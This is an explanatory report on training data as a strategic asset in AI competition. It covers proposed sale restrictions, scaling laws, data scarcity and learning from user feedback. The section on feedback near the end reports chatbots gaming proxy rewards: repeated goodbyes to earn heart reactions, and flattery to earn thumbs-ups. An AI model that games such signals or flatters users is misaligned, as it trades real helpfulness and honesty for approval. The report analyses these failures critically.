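# Data as a strategic asset in AI competition, and proposals to restrict its sale

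## What counts as training data, and what it means to sell it

Training data is the material an AI model learns from. It includes web pages, books, computer code, photographs, logs of what people click and buy, worked solutions by experts, and practice tasks that are scored automatically. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gather it in enormous quantities, and companies and governments treat large datasets as an advantage in building AI.

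The belief that data is a strategic asset lies behind several proposals to limit its sale. Some supporters want to keep a handful of companies from controlling the most capable AI. Others want to hold back a rival country, usually China. Still others want to slow frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) everywhere. All the proposals assume that more or better data makes a model more capable, that a more capable model brings power in a market or between states, and that a limit on sales keeps data from someone who would otherwise have had it.

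### What a model learns from

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets these numbers. Software feeds the model text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error and moves on to more text.

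In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it, and developers can use almost any writing. They want a great deal of it. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure that state law requires, puts the company's datasets at "trillions of tokens". To predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, a model has to learn some chemistry. A model's average prediction error falls so regularly as the model and its dataset grow that researchers fit formulas, called scaling laws, to the decline.

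After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training shapes what it can and will do, using much less data than pretraining but of a more expensive kind. People write good answers, and the model trains on them much as it trained on web pages. People also compare two answers to the same request, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. For skills that software can check, developers use a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workplace or task in which the model practises and gets an automatic score. An environment might contain a copy of a real program with a bug in it and a set of tests. The model tries to fix the bug many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that passed. A developer who buys an environment gets the task and the scoring program, and the model generates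 the attempts itself.

Training data can also come from other models. Synthetic data is generated by AI models rather than people, and distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists publicly accessible and licensed datasets, datasets the developer commissioned, and datasets it generated "using synthetic distilled data".

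The closest thing to an official list of what counts as training data is the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the template divides that content into public datasets, licensed data, other private datasets from third parties, scraped web content, data from the developer's own users, and synthetic data. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training. It need not cover material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model also learns from it.

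### Who holds the data

Much training data is not about any particular person. Personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, is concentrated in fewer places.

| Holder | What the records show | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search companies | What people want to know and which results they choose | Google, Microsoft (Bing) |
| Social networks | Posts, photographs, arguments, reactions | Meta, X, Reddit |
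| Online shops | Product searches, purchases, returns, reviews | Amazon |
| Phone and operating-system makers | Location, app use, device settings | Apple, Google |
| Workplace software companies | Documents, code, career histories | Microsoft (LinkedIn, GitHub) |
| Chatbot companies | Questions, drafts, corrections, ratings of answers | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Data brokers | Profiles that combine many of the above | Acxiom |
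| Governments | Tax, health, census and scientific records | US federal agencies |

The companies in the first six rows mostly hold first-party data, which they collect from their own users. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) reports that Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, and that people upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopoly, but the practices she describes are well documented. Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, Microsoft drew on LinkedIn and GitHub, and X passed its users' posts to Elon Musk's AI company xAI for its model Grok. A company that runs a popular chatbot also gets data from each conversation. If that data improves the product and the better product attracts more users, the company has a data feedback loop. Economists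 disagree about how strong such loops are.

A data broker sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. This data includes biographical information, browsing history and location, according to *Exploring the White House's Executive Order to Limit Data Transfers to Foreign*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Data vendors also "sell data", but their business is different. They make or gather training data to order for AI developers. A vendor might hire physicians to write and grade medical questions, or programmers to build reinforcement-learning environments. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) names Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen as specialists of this kind.

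A restriction on selling personal data may not cover data written to train AI models. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14117* (2024) called for limits on transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to rival countries. The Justice Department's detailed rule excludes data that do not relate to an individual. It covers a file that tracks 5,000 American phones, but not a set of chemistry problems that hired chemists wrote to train a model.

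Governments hold data as well as regulate it, and some of what they hold is directly useful to AI developers. After President Donald Trump ordered a platform to use federal data in AI, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that directing private investment towards science would require "the data sets that are contained across our national labs", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*.

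### How data changes hands

AI companies often get training data without buying it. A company that trains on its own users' posts or searches needs only terms of service that permit the use. Radsch describes large platforms rewriting those terms to allow AI training, mostly without explicit notice and with users opted in by default. Meta let Europeans opt out only after a backlash and lawsuits.

Scraping involves no seller either. A program called a crawler visits web pages and copies them, usually without payment and sometimes without the publisher's knowledge. Developers collected much of their pretraining text this way. Platforms that once tolerated crawlers now tend to forbid them. X restricted both the use of its posts for AI training and access to its API, which lets outside software request data in bulk. Google trains on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so breaks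 its terms.

A platform that blocks crawlers can charge for access. Under a licence, the holder keeps the data and lets others use it, typically for a set period and purpose. Radsch reports that Reddit made deals worth $60 million with both Google and OpenAI for a continuous supply of its users' posts. The payment went beyond cash, since the agreements also tied Reddit to Google's cloud service and made OpenAI an advertising partner. Reddit could still license the same posts to others, and it asked Microsoft to pay too.

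In an outright sale, the buyer receives a copy to keep. Brokers sell data this way, and may sell the same file to many customers. A vendor that makes data to order can promise a customer exclusivity or sell the same set of tasks to a competitor.

A buyer can also obtain data by acquiring the company that holds it. When xAI acquired X, it gained control of the archive and the daily flow of new posts, and could deny competitors access to both, although no dataset was put on the market. Laws define "sale" differently, so a restriction on it might or might not cover a merger, a licence or a free exchange between partners.

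Data can be transferred without being sold. Biden's order lists vendor, employment and investment agreements, along with data brokerage, as ways a foreign government could get Americans' records. For example, an engineer with a login and an obligation to a foreign intelligence service can copy a database that nobody offered for sale.

### Why data is not the new oil

Data is non-rival, meaning that many parties can use it at once without using it up. Ten developers can train on the same encyclopedia, and each gets the full text. Data is, like oil, a valuable input, but the slogan "data is the new oil" is a misleading guide to policy because oil is gone once someone burns it.

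Data is easy to copy, and recovering the copies is nearly impossible. Hausenloy and colleagues contrast data with the computing power that AI training needs. A data centre full of specialised chips is hard to hide, but a dataset fits on hard drives, and once it leaks, no authority can expect to find every copy. Even a buyer who deletes a file keeps most of its value if a model has already trained on it, because what the model learned remains in its parameters. An oil embargo starts to hurt when the customer's stocks run out, but a data embargo only stops new deliveries, and the buyer can keep using the data it already has.

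A holder can keep control of data by not releasing it. Hausenloy and colleagues call data "often non-excludable", meaning that it is difficult to keep people away from it once it is available. That describes a public web page but not Google's search logs, which have never been available to anyone else. A holder can use such records every day and still keep them secret indefinitely. Radsch gives this as a reason why competitors cannot get first-party data, which is generated inside closed systems that the holder runs.

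Disclosure laws leave most of that secrecy intact. The European Commission asks developers only which of three very broad size ranges their training data falls into for each type of content, and it does not ask for the mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides one set of disclosures for that model and all its later releases. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's law gave general descriptions and withheld details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

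Training data is more like a secret recipe than like oil. Any number of cooks could use the recipe, its owner profits by keeping it secret, and a ban on selling recipes would not affect an owner who never meant to sell.

### Three aims that pull apart

People who want to restrict data sales often use the same terms but have different goals. The phrase "concentration of AI capability" often causes confusion because it can mean that few companies hold the most capable AI or that few countries do. Marty and Warin (2025) distinguish the two meanings in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*. They argue that data and computing power, more than talent or clever design, now determine who can build leading models, and that both are concentrated in a few firms and a few places.

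**Preventing concentration among companies.** The worry is that firms with billions of users will gain a lead from their data that no newcomer can close. Marty and Warin also report that the scholars Abbott and Marar disagree, because they think open data and data markets give start-ups enough to train on, while synthetic data and better algorithms reduce how much they need. If Abbott and Marar are right about data markets, closing those markets would hurt start-ups first.

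One argument for restricting data sales is that they help rival countries develop AI. Biden's order rests partly on the claim that bulk data can "fuel the creation and refinement of AI" in countries hostile to the United States, though more of its text is about espionage and blackmail. More recently, *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) objects to American firms building training data and selling it to Chinese laboratories, and argues that the US government could stop the sales under existing law. The aim is to keep the data from Chinese companies, however many American companies have it.

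Hausenloy and colleagues argue that governments could slow frontier AI by controlling access to scarce data. The data a model needs grows roughly in line with the computing power used to train it, and by an estimate they cite, developers could exhaust suitable public data between 2026 and 2032. Governments that controlled access to the remaining data could then keep AI capability from growing faster than society can manage. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has a weakness, because developers can make synthetic data in private and more efficient models may need less data of any kind. They recommend measures milder than a ban, including a know-your-customer rule, which would require data vendors to check who is buying certain datasets and tell the government.

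Suppose a law bars online platforms from selling or licensing their users' posts to any AI developer. A start-up with no users of its own loses Reddit as a source. Google loses Reddit too, but it can still train on YouTube, which it owns. Developers get less data overall, which suits people who want frontier AI to slow down. But Google's advantage over the start-up probably grows, which is what opponents of corporate concentration want to prevent.

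### How data became a "strategic asset"

The phrase "strategic asset" predates Executive Order 14117 by more than a decade and does not appear in it, though accounts of the phrase often begin with the order. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, titled its commentary on the order *Recognizing the Strategic Value of Data*.

The phrase "strategic asset" entered US policy as an argument for openness. The *Open Data Policy* (2013), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), called information "a valuable national resource and a strategic asset" and told agencies to manage it in ways that promote openness. The President's Management Agenda of 2018 made "leveraging data as a strategic asset" a government-wide goal, which led to the Federal Data Strategy. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) repeats the phrase,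 again in support of public access. China's cabinet, the State Council, used similar language in its *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data* (2015), which says data "has become a fundamental strategic national resource".

Biden's 2024 order added the idea of denying data to others. In its fact sheet on the resulting rule, the Justice Department quoted that year's National Counterintelligence Strategy on foreign adversaries' "broader focus on data as a strategic resource".

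The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is now the usual citation for the claim that data is a strategic asset, but its wording is narrower than many citations suggest. In AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the sentence beginning "High-quality data has become a national strategic asset" opens a passage headed "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets". The plan says other countries have raced ahead in amassing scientific data, and it proposes producing more data and widening access to it. Examples include secure computing facilities where researchers can use restricted federal data and a possible programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land. The passage mentions privacy as a condition to respect but contains no proposal to limit the sale of personal data.

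The data industry has since adopted the phrase. On 5 December 2026, Max Fenkell of Scale AI called the data used to train and test frontier models "a strategic asset" in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*. He said that his company refuses to sell to Chinese laboratories and has turned down revenue as a result. Scale AI also sells to the US military, and would gain if customers held its competitors to the same standard.

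## How much better models get with more data

People who call data a strategic asset assume that a developer who gets more of it will build a better model. Researchers have found that more pretraining text lowers a model's prediction error, but each doubling lowers it by less than the one before. Developers have also found ways to improve models with little new human writing.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

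The best-known measurement dates from 2022, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models. They had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and learned from between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token at the end of pretraining. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody's writing is fully predictable. The second term is the error added by having a finite model, and the third is the error added by having finite data. The constants A = 406.4 and B = 410.7 set the size of these added errors, and the exponents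 set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

DeepMind advised developers to double the training data whenever they doubled a model's size. Developers had been building bigger models but training them on roughly the same amount of text. To test the advice, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

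Suppose a developer doubles its training data from 15 trillion tokens to 30 trillion. The data term, 410.7/D^0.28, falls from 0.084 to 0.069. Every doubling cuts it by the same proportion, about 18 per cent. But the data term is a small part of the total. For a model with a trillion parameters, L falls from about 1.81 to 1.79, a drop of less than 1 per cent. Unlimited further text could lower L by at most another 0.069.

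These figures extrapolate well beyond the experiments used to fit the formula, since 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest dataset DeepMind used. The original fit was also wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart by reading the colour of each dot, and refitted the formula.

| | Published fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
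| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A, and exponent of N | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.01, 0.3478 |
| B, and exponent of D | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085.43, 0.3658 |
| Data term at 15 trillion tokens | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Data term at 30 trillion tokens | 0.069 | 0.025 |
| Cut from doubling the data | 18% | 22% |

With the corrected numbers, doubling the data removes a larger share of a much smaller term, so L falls about half as much as in the first calculation. The original researchers confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before finding the best values. Rounding the exponents for publication also made the fit worse.

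The advice about balancing model size and data still holds. In the corrected fit, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results also hold under three different ways of counting parameters. Newer formulas predict more accurately, though. In the tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), a revised law had less than half the error of the Chinchilla law when predicting results for datasets larger than those used in the fit.

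### What a lower error means for ability

An 18 per cent cut in the data term does not make a model 18 per cent better at anything a user would notice. L is an average over every token, so a comma counts as much as the decisive step in a proof. A tiny change in L can come from a large change in how well the model predicts the few tokens that matter most for a hard task.

OpenAI's chief scientist gave some sense of the scale when he released the company's internal measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses the term log-perplexity, which is another name for L. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, the typical chance that a model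 assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47. (These scores are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because the test text is different.)

The usual explanation for such large effects is that a model can predict unfamiliar text well only if it has found some structure in the world the text describes. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, attributes this view to the team that trained GPT-4.5.

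Nobody has a formula for predicting a particular skill from a model's loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. An official designing a restriction could therefore estimate how much higher a rival's loss would be without a trillion tokens, but not which abilities the rival's model would lack.

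### Training on the same text again

D in the Chinchilla formula counts fresh text. A developer who runs out can train on the same text again, and each full pass is called an epoch. The first few repeats help a lot, because a model does not absorb everything on one pass. Then the benefit shrinks, and a large model may start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting other text. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues put the start of diminishing returns at around four epochs.

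Later experiments show that the limit depends on the text and the model. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) tested German, which has much less web text than English. Models trained repeatedly on a small, carefully chosen set of text beat models trained only on new, randomly chosen text, and the benefit lasted well past four epochs. Doubling a one-billion-parameter model's training on the chosen set, from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, raised its average test score by 2.08 points, more than twice the gain for a model about a third of its size.

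Training on repeated data takes more computing power than training on fresh data. In particle physics, *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) found that models trained on repeated data needed roughly ten times as much computation to reach the same loss. The ratio may well differ for language, but the same tradeoff applies, so only developers with plenty of chips can partly make up for a shortage of text by repeating it.

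Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers need to discard so much text. One widely used dataset keeps only about 1 per cent of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The team took a sample of 670 million tokens from the archive, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on the sample and each version for many epochs. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did best with the unfiltered sample. The researchers then added web pages with their words in random order. Related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in these pages, and adding them helped the larger models too.

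The German result and that of Mohri and colleagues seem to conflict because the two experiments measure different things. Careful selection works better when computing power is limited, while Mohri's team looked for the best result regardless of how much computing power it took. They estimate that all of Common Crawl as it stood before 2023, 240 trillion tokens, would give better results than a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 1.7 million times what Chinchilla took. Still, developers could later use the text they now discard, without buying anything.

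### How much text there is

The most widely cited estimate of public text comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group. Mohri and colleagues report that estimate as 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the internet. Villalobos and colleagues estimate how many pages search engines index, multiply by the average amount of text on a page, and adjust for quality and the value of repetition. Common Crawl's size, 240 trillion tokens, suggests that the range is about right. Five doublings from 15 trillion tokens would reach 480 trillion, close to the top of the range. That increase would lower L by about 0.05 according to the published Chinchilla fit, or about 0.02 according to the corrected fit.

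Private text is harder to count because nobody can crawl it, so an estimate has to multiply the number of people by how much they write. Suppose four billion people each write 50 words a day in emails, messages and documents. They would produce about 100 trillion tokens a year, and two to five years of their writing would equal the whole public stock. Both inputs are guesses, and the total could easily be several times larger or smaller. No single developer could get all of this text, because it is spread across many companies and encryption hides some of it even from them. Much of it is also repetitive.

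Epoch AI projected the growth of training datasets and forecast that public text would run out between 2026 and 2032, when the largest dataset would equal the entire stock. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, repeats this forecast as current. The forecast period has only just begun, so the forecast has neither come true nor failed. OpenAI's disclosure of "trillions of tokens" is too vague to show how close the company is to the limit.

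New text seems to be getting harder to find. AI companies have been buying old books in orders of between 1,000 and a million volumes, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 report from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Some languages have much less text than others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3 per cent of web content. Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. The web also keeps growing, but people are writing a smaller share of what is added. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that found traces of AI writing in over a third of the pages put online after ChatGPT came out.

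A developer who had used every suitable page could keep training by repeating those pages, filtering less strictly or turning to other sources.

### Substitutes for new human text

Synthetic data is the most direct substitute for human writing. A model can turn a textbook chapter into hundreds of questions and answers, or write many solutions to a problem so that software can keep the correct ones. The known danger is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. In their experiments, models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lost the rare cases in the original data and produced increasingly average output. This finding concerns indiscriminate use, and developers can check synthetic text and mix it with human writing. It is unclear how much this extends the supply of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*,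 write that the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a dataset without harming the model.

Developers can also label more data with the same amount of expert labour. 姚 describes a project at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records instead of labelling every record by hand. They refined the rules against 3,200 expert-labelled records, and the resulting model identified one cancer subtype with 93 per cent accuracy. The rules saved expert time, but the hospital still needed the patients' records.

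Better methods let developers get more out of the data they already have. Patel and Han compared public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the later ones drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick the most useful pages. The gain from better datasets therefore came from collecting and sorting free text, which a limit on data sales would not affect. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection probably matters less for large models, which fits what Mohri and colleagues found.

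Reinforcement learning, in which models practice on automatically scored tasks, has probably done the most to make their abilities depend less on training text. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning. The one exception among its four measures was based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training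 had not focused on.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress comes from sources other than better pretraining. He studied 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, he estimated that a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent) did not depend on better pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models.

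Data still matters, because somebody has to design the practice tasks and write the scoring programs, but the kind of data that is scarce has changed. A developer may have all the web pages it can use and still want more good tasks, which data vendors sell.

### The 2026 loss record

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since February 2026. If a shortage of text were holding back pretraining, the loss of the leading models should be levelling off instead. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

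A scaling law with fixed constants predicts smaller gains from each doubling, so something else must have changed. OpenAI could have increased its inputs much faster than before, found better methods, or both. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep fall partly reflects this catching up and may not last. Pachocki expects further progress, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

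The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and it admits that the test sample is small. Recent models also train more on code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Ivanov found similar results on web text and code for the open models he studied, which makes this last concern somewhat less serious.

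Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. A sharp fall in loss also does not guarantee an equally sharp rise in ability. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the broader capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggested on 5 December that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

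OpenAI's loss fell fastest in the first year of the forecast window, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the bottleneck claim, that a leading developer can no longer improve pretraining because public text is running short. But this does not show that data had stopped mattering. OpenAI plotted its models by date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have liked to see them plotted against computing power, which would help to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. Better data could also account for some of the fall, whether from synthetic text, licensed archives or a different mix of sources. Raschka expects dull work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data, to keep producing gains.

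OpenAI is also unusually well placed to replace text that it could no longer buy, because it has vast computing power, a large research staff and more than a billion users. A developer with few chips and no users would find this harder.

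## What personal data teaches a model that public text does not

A company with a billion users has records that web crawlers cannot copy. These records show what people ask for, which answers they reject, how they do their jobs and what each person prefers. Developers use the records in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some uses than for others.

### Private writing as extra text

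Emails, messages and internal documents can go into pretraining like any other text. Together they may rival the public web in size, but their content is the stronger reason to train on them. People rarely publish the first draft of a contract, the argument that changed it or the spreadsheet behind a decision. The web mostly holds finished work, and a model trained on private material might learn how people produce it.

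The argument is plausible, but developers have published little evidence for it, and their policies exclude much of the most private text from training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford comparison of six American developers' privacy policies, reports that Meta trains on posts, photos and captions but not private messages. Developers also typically exclude data from business customers, who write many of the contracts and spreadsheets.

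### What people ask and where answers fail

A chat log contains a request, an answer and often the user's reaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 per cent of user messages, people tried again with a clarification or some hint of what was wrong. After the fifth turn, the share was 83 per cent. Only 1.25 per cent of messages were praise.

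The first use of conversation logs is to find a model's faults. Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger sometimes replied in English to people writing in Hindi. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta's engineers gathered such failures from live conversations, trained on corrected examples and cut the failure rate on a hard test set from 75 to 1.5 per cent. They could not have found these failures in public text, even though it contains plenty of Hindi.

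Fresh logs seem to work better than old ones. Nie and colleagues trained the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the newest version and once on prompts from earlier versions. In a live comparison, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users chat, was 10.6 per cent higher with the first model than with the second. A buyer of another company's old logs would miss some of this benefit, because those logs would record a different model's failures.

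### Learning from corrections

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on users' follow-up messages. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence about water being wet, and complains. The method runs the same model over its original answer twice, with and without the complaint in the prompt, and compares the probability of each token:

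A = log [ p(token | conversation, complaint) / p(token | conversation) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. If the probability of "water" falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the complaint is in the prompt, A is about −1.6, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. Training reinforces tokens whose probability rises, and neither adjustment requires anyone to rate or label anything.

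The team trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded about 50,000 exchanges.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality) | IFEval (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (hard maths and coding) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
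| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small, and the largest is in the scores a judge model gave the model's answers. Knowledge barely improved. But ChatGPT wrote the answers in these conversations, so even small gains show that old logs from another company's model have some value.

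Jin and colleagues had Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5 per cent of the time before training and 52.0 per cent afterwards. A control model that rewrote the answers without seeing the feedback reached 46.3 per cent. The feedback therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 19.5 points gained, and practice on real people's requests may explain much of the rest. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the feedback added half a point.

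Feedback is also noisy because users contradict themselves, ask for harmful things or complain about good answers. When Jin and colleagues skipped the step that filters out poor examples, their gain on the user test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Researchers disagree about how much models can still learn from user feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such results to the automatic judges that score the answers. They asked models to revise 1,000 answers from real conversations. A large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the user's feedback and 70 per cent without it, while a small model did so in 53 per cent with feedback and 26 per cent without.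 When the large model fixed the problem only with feedback, the judge preferred that revision just 34 per cent of the time.

Those figures call for some caution. The grading model's verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the team tested revisions of single answers without training a model on them. They also found that only 47.9 per cent of the feedback applied to everyone asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, a model that learned from that preference would serve other people worse.

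### From a reaction to a changed model

Most people never explain what was wrong with a chatbot's response, but they click, edit, accept and retry. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one such action, reacting with a heart emoji, to train its chatbot to respond differently.

1. A user of the Meta AI chatbot holds a finger on an answer and picks a heart. About 0.1 per cent of answers get one.
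2. Engineers collect a million conversations and label each by whether the last answer got a heart. They oversample the hearts so that they make up a tenth of the examples.
3. They train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that an answer will get a heart.
4. The chatbot writes four answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards the best one. Other reward models score helpfulness and safety, so hearts are only part of the goal.
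5. Meta gives the new chatbot to randomly chosen users and compares its hearts with those of the old one.

Each version in the live test answered at least a million prompts. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and tripling the weight raised it by 28 per cent, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent in the first version and 16 per cent in the second.

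Heart reactions were a poor guide to quality. People often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training rewarded goodbyes. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the second version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and false answers.

Nie and colleagues found the same problem with the thumbs-up button. Users tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups learns to flatter. The researchers therefore used thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions they released increased engagement, by up to 19.4 per cent in depth, but engagement does not measure ability. The last version before the public launch scored 50.5 per cent on a maths benchmark, compared with 68.0 per cent for the original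 Llama model.

Programmers give a more useful signal, because they keep code that works. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests edits as people type and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

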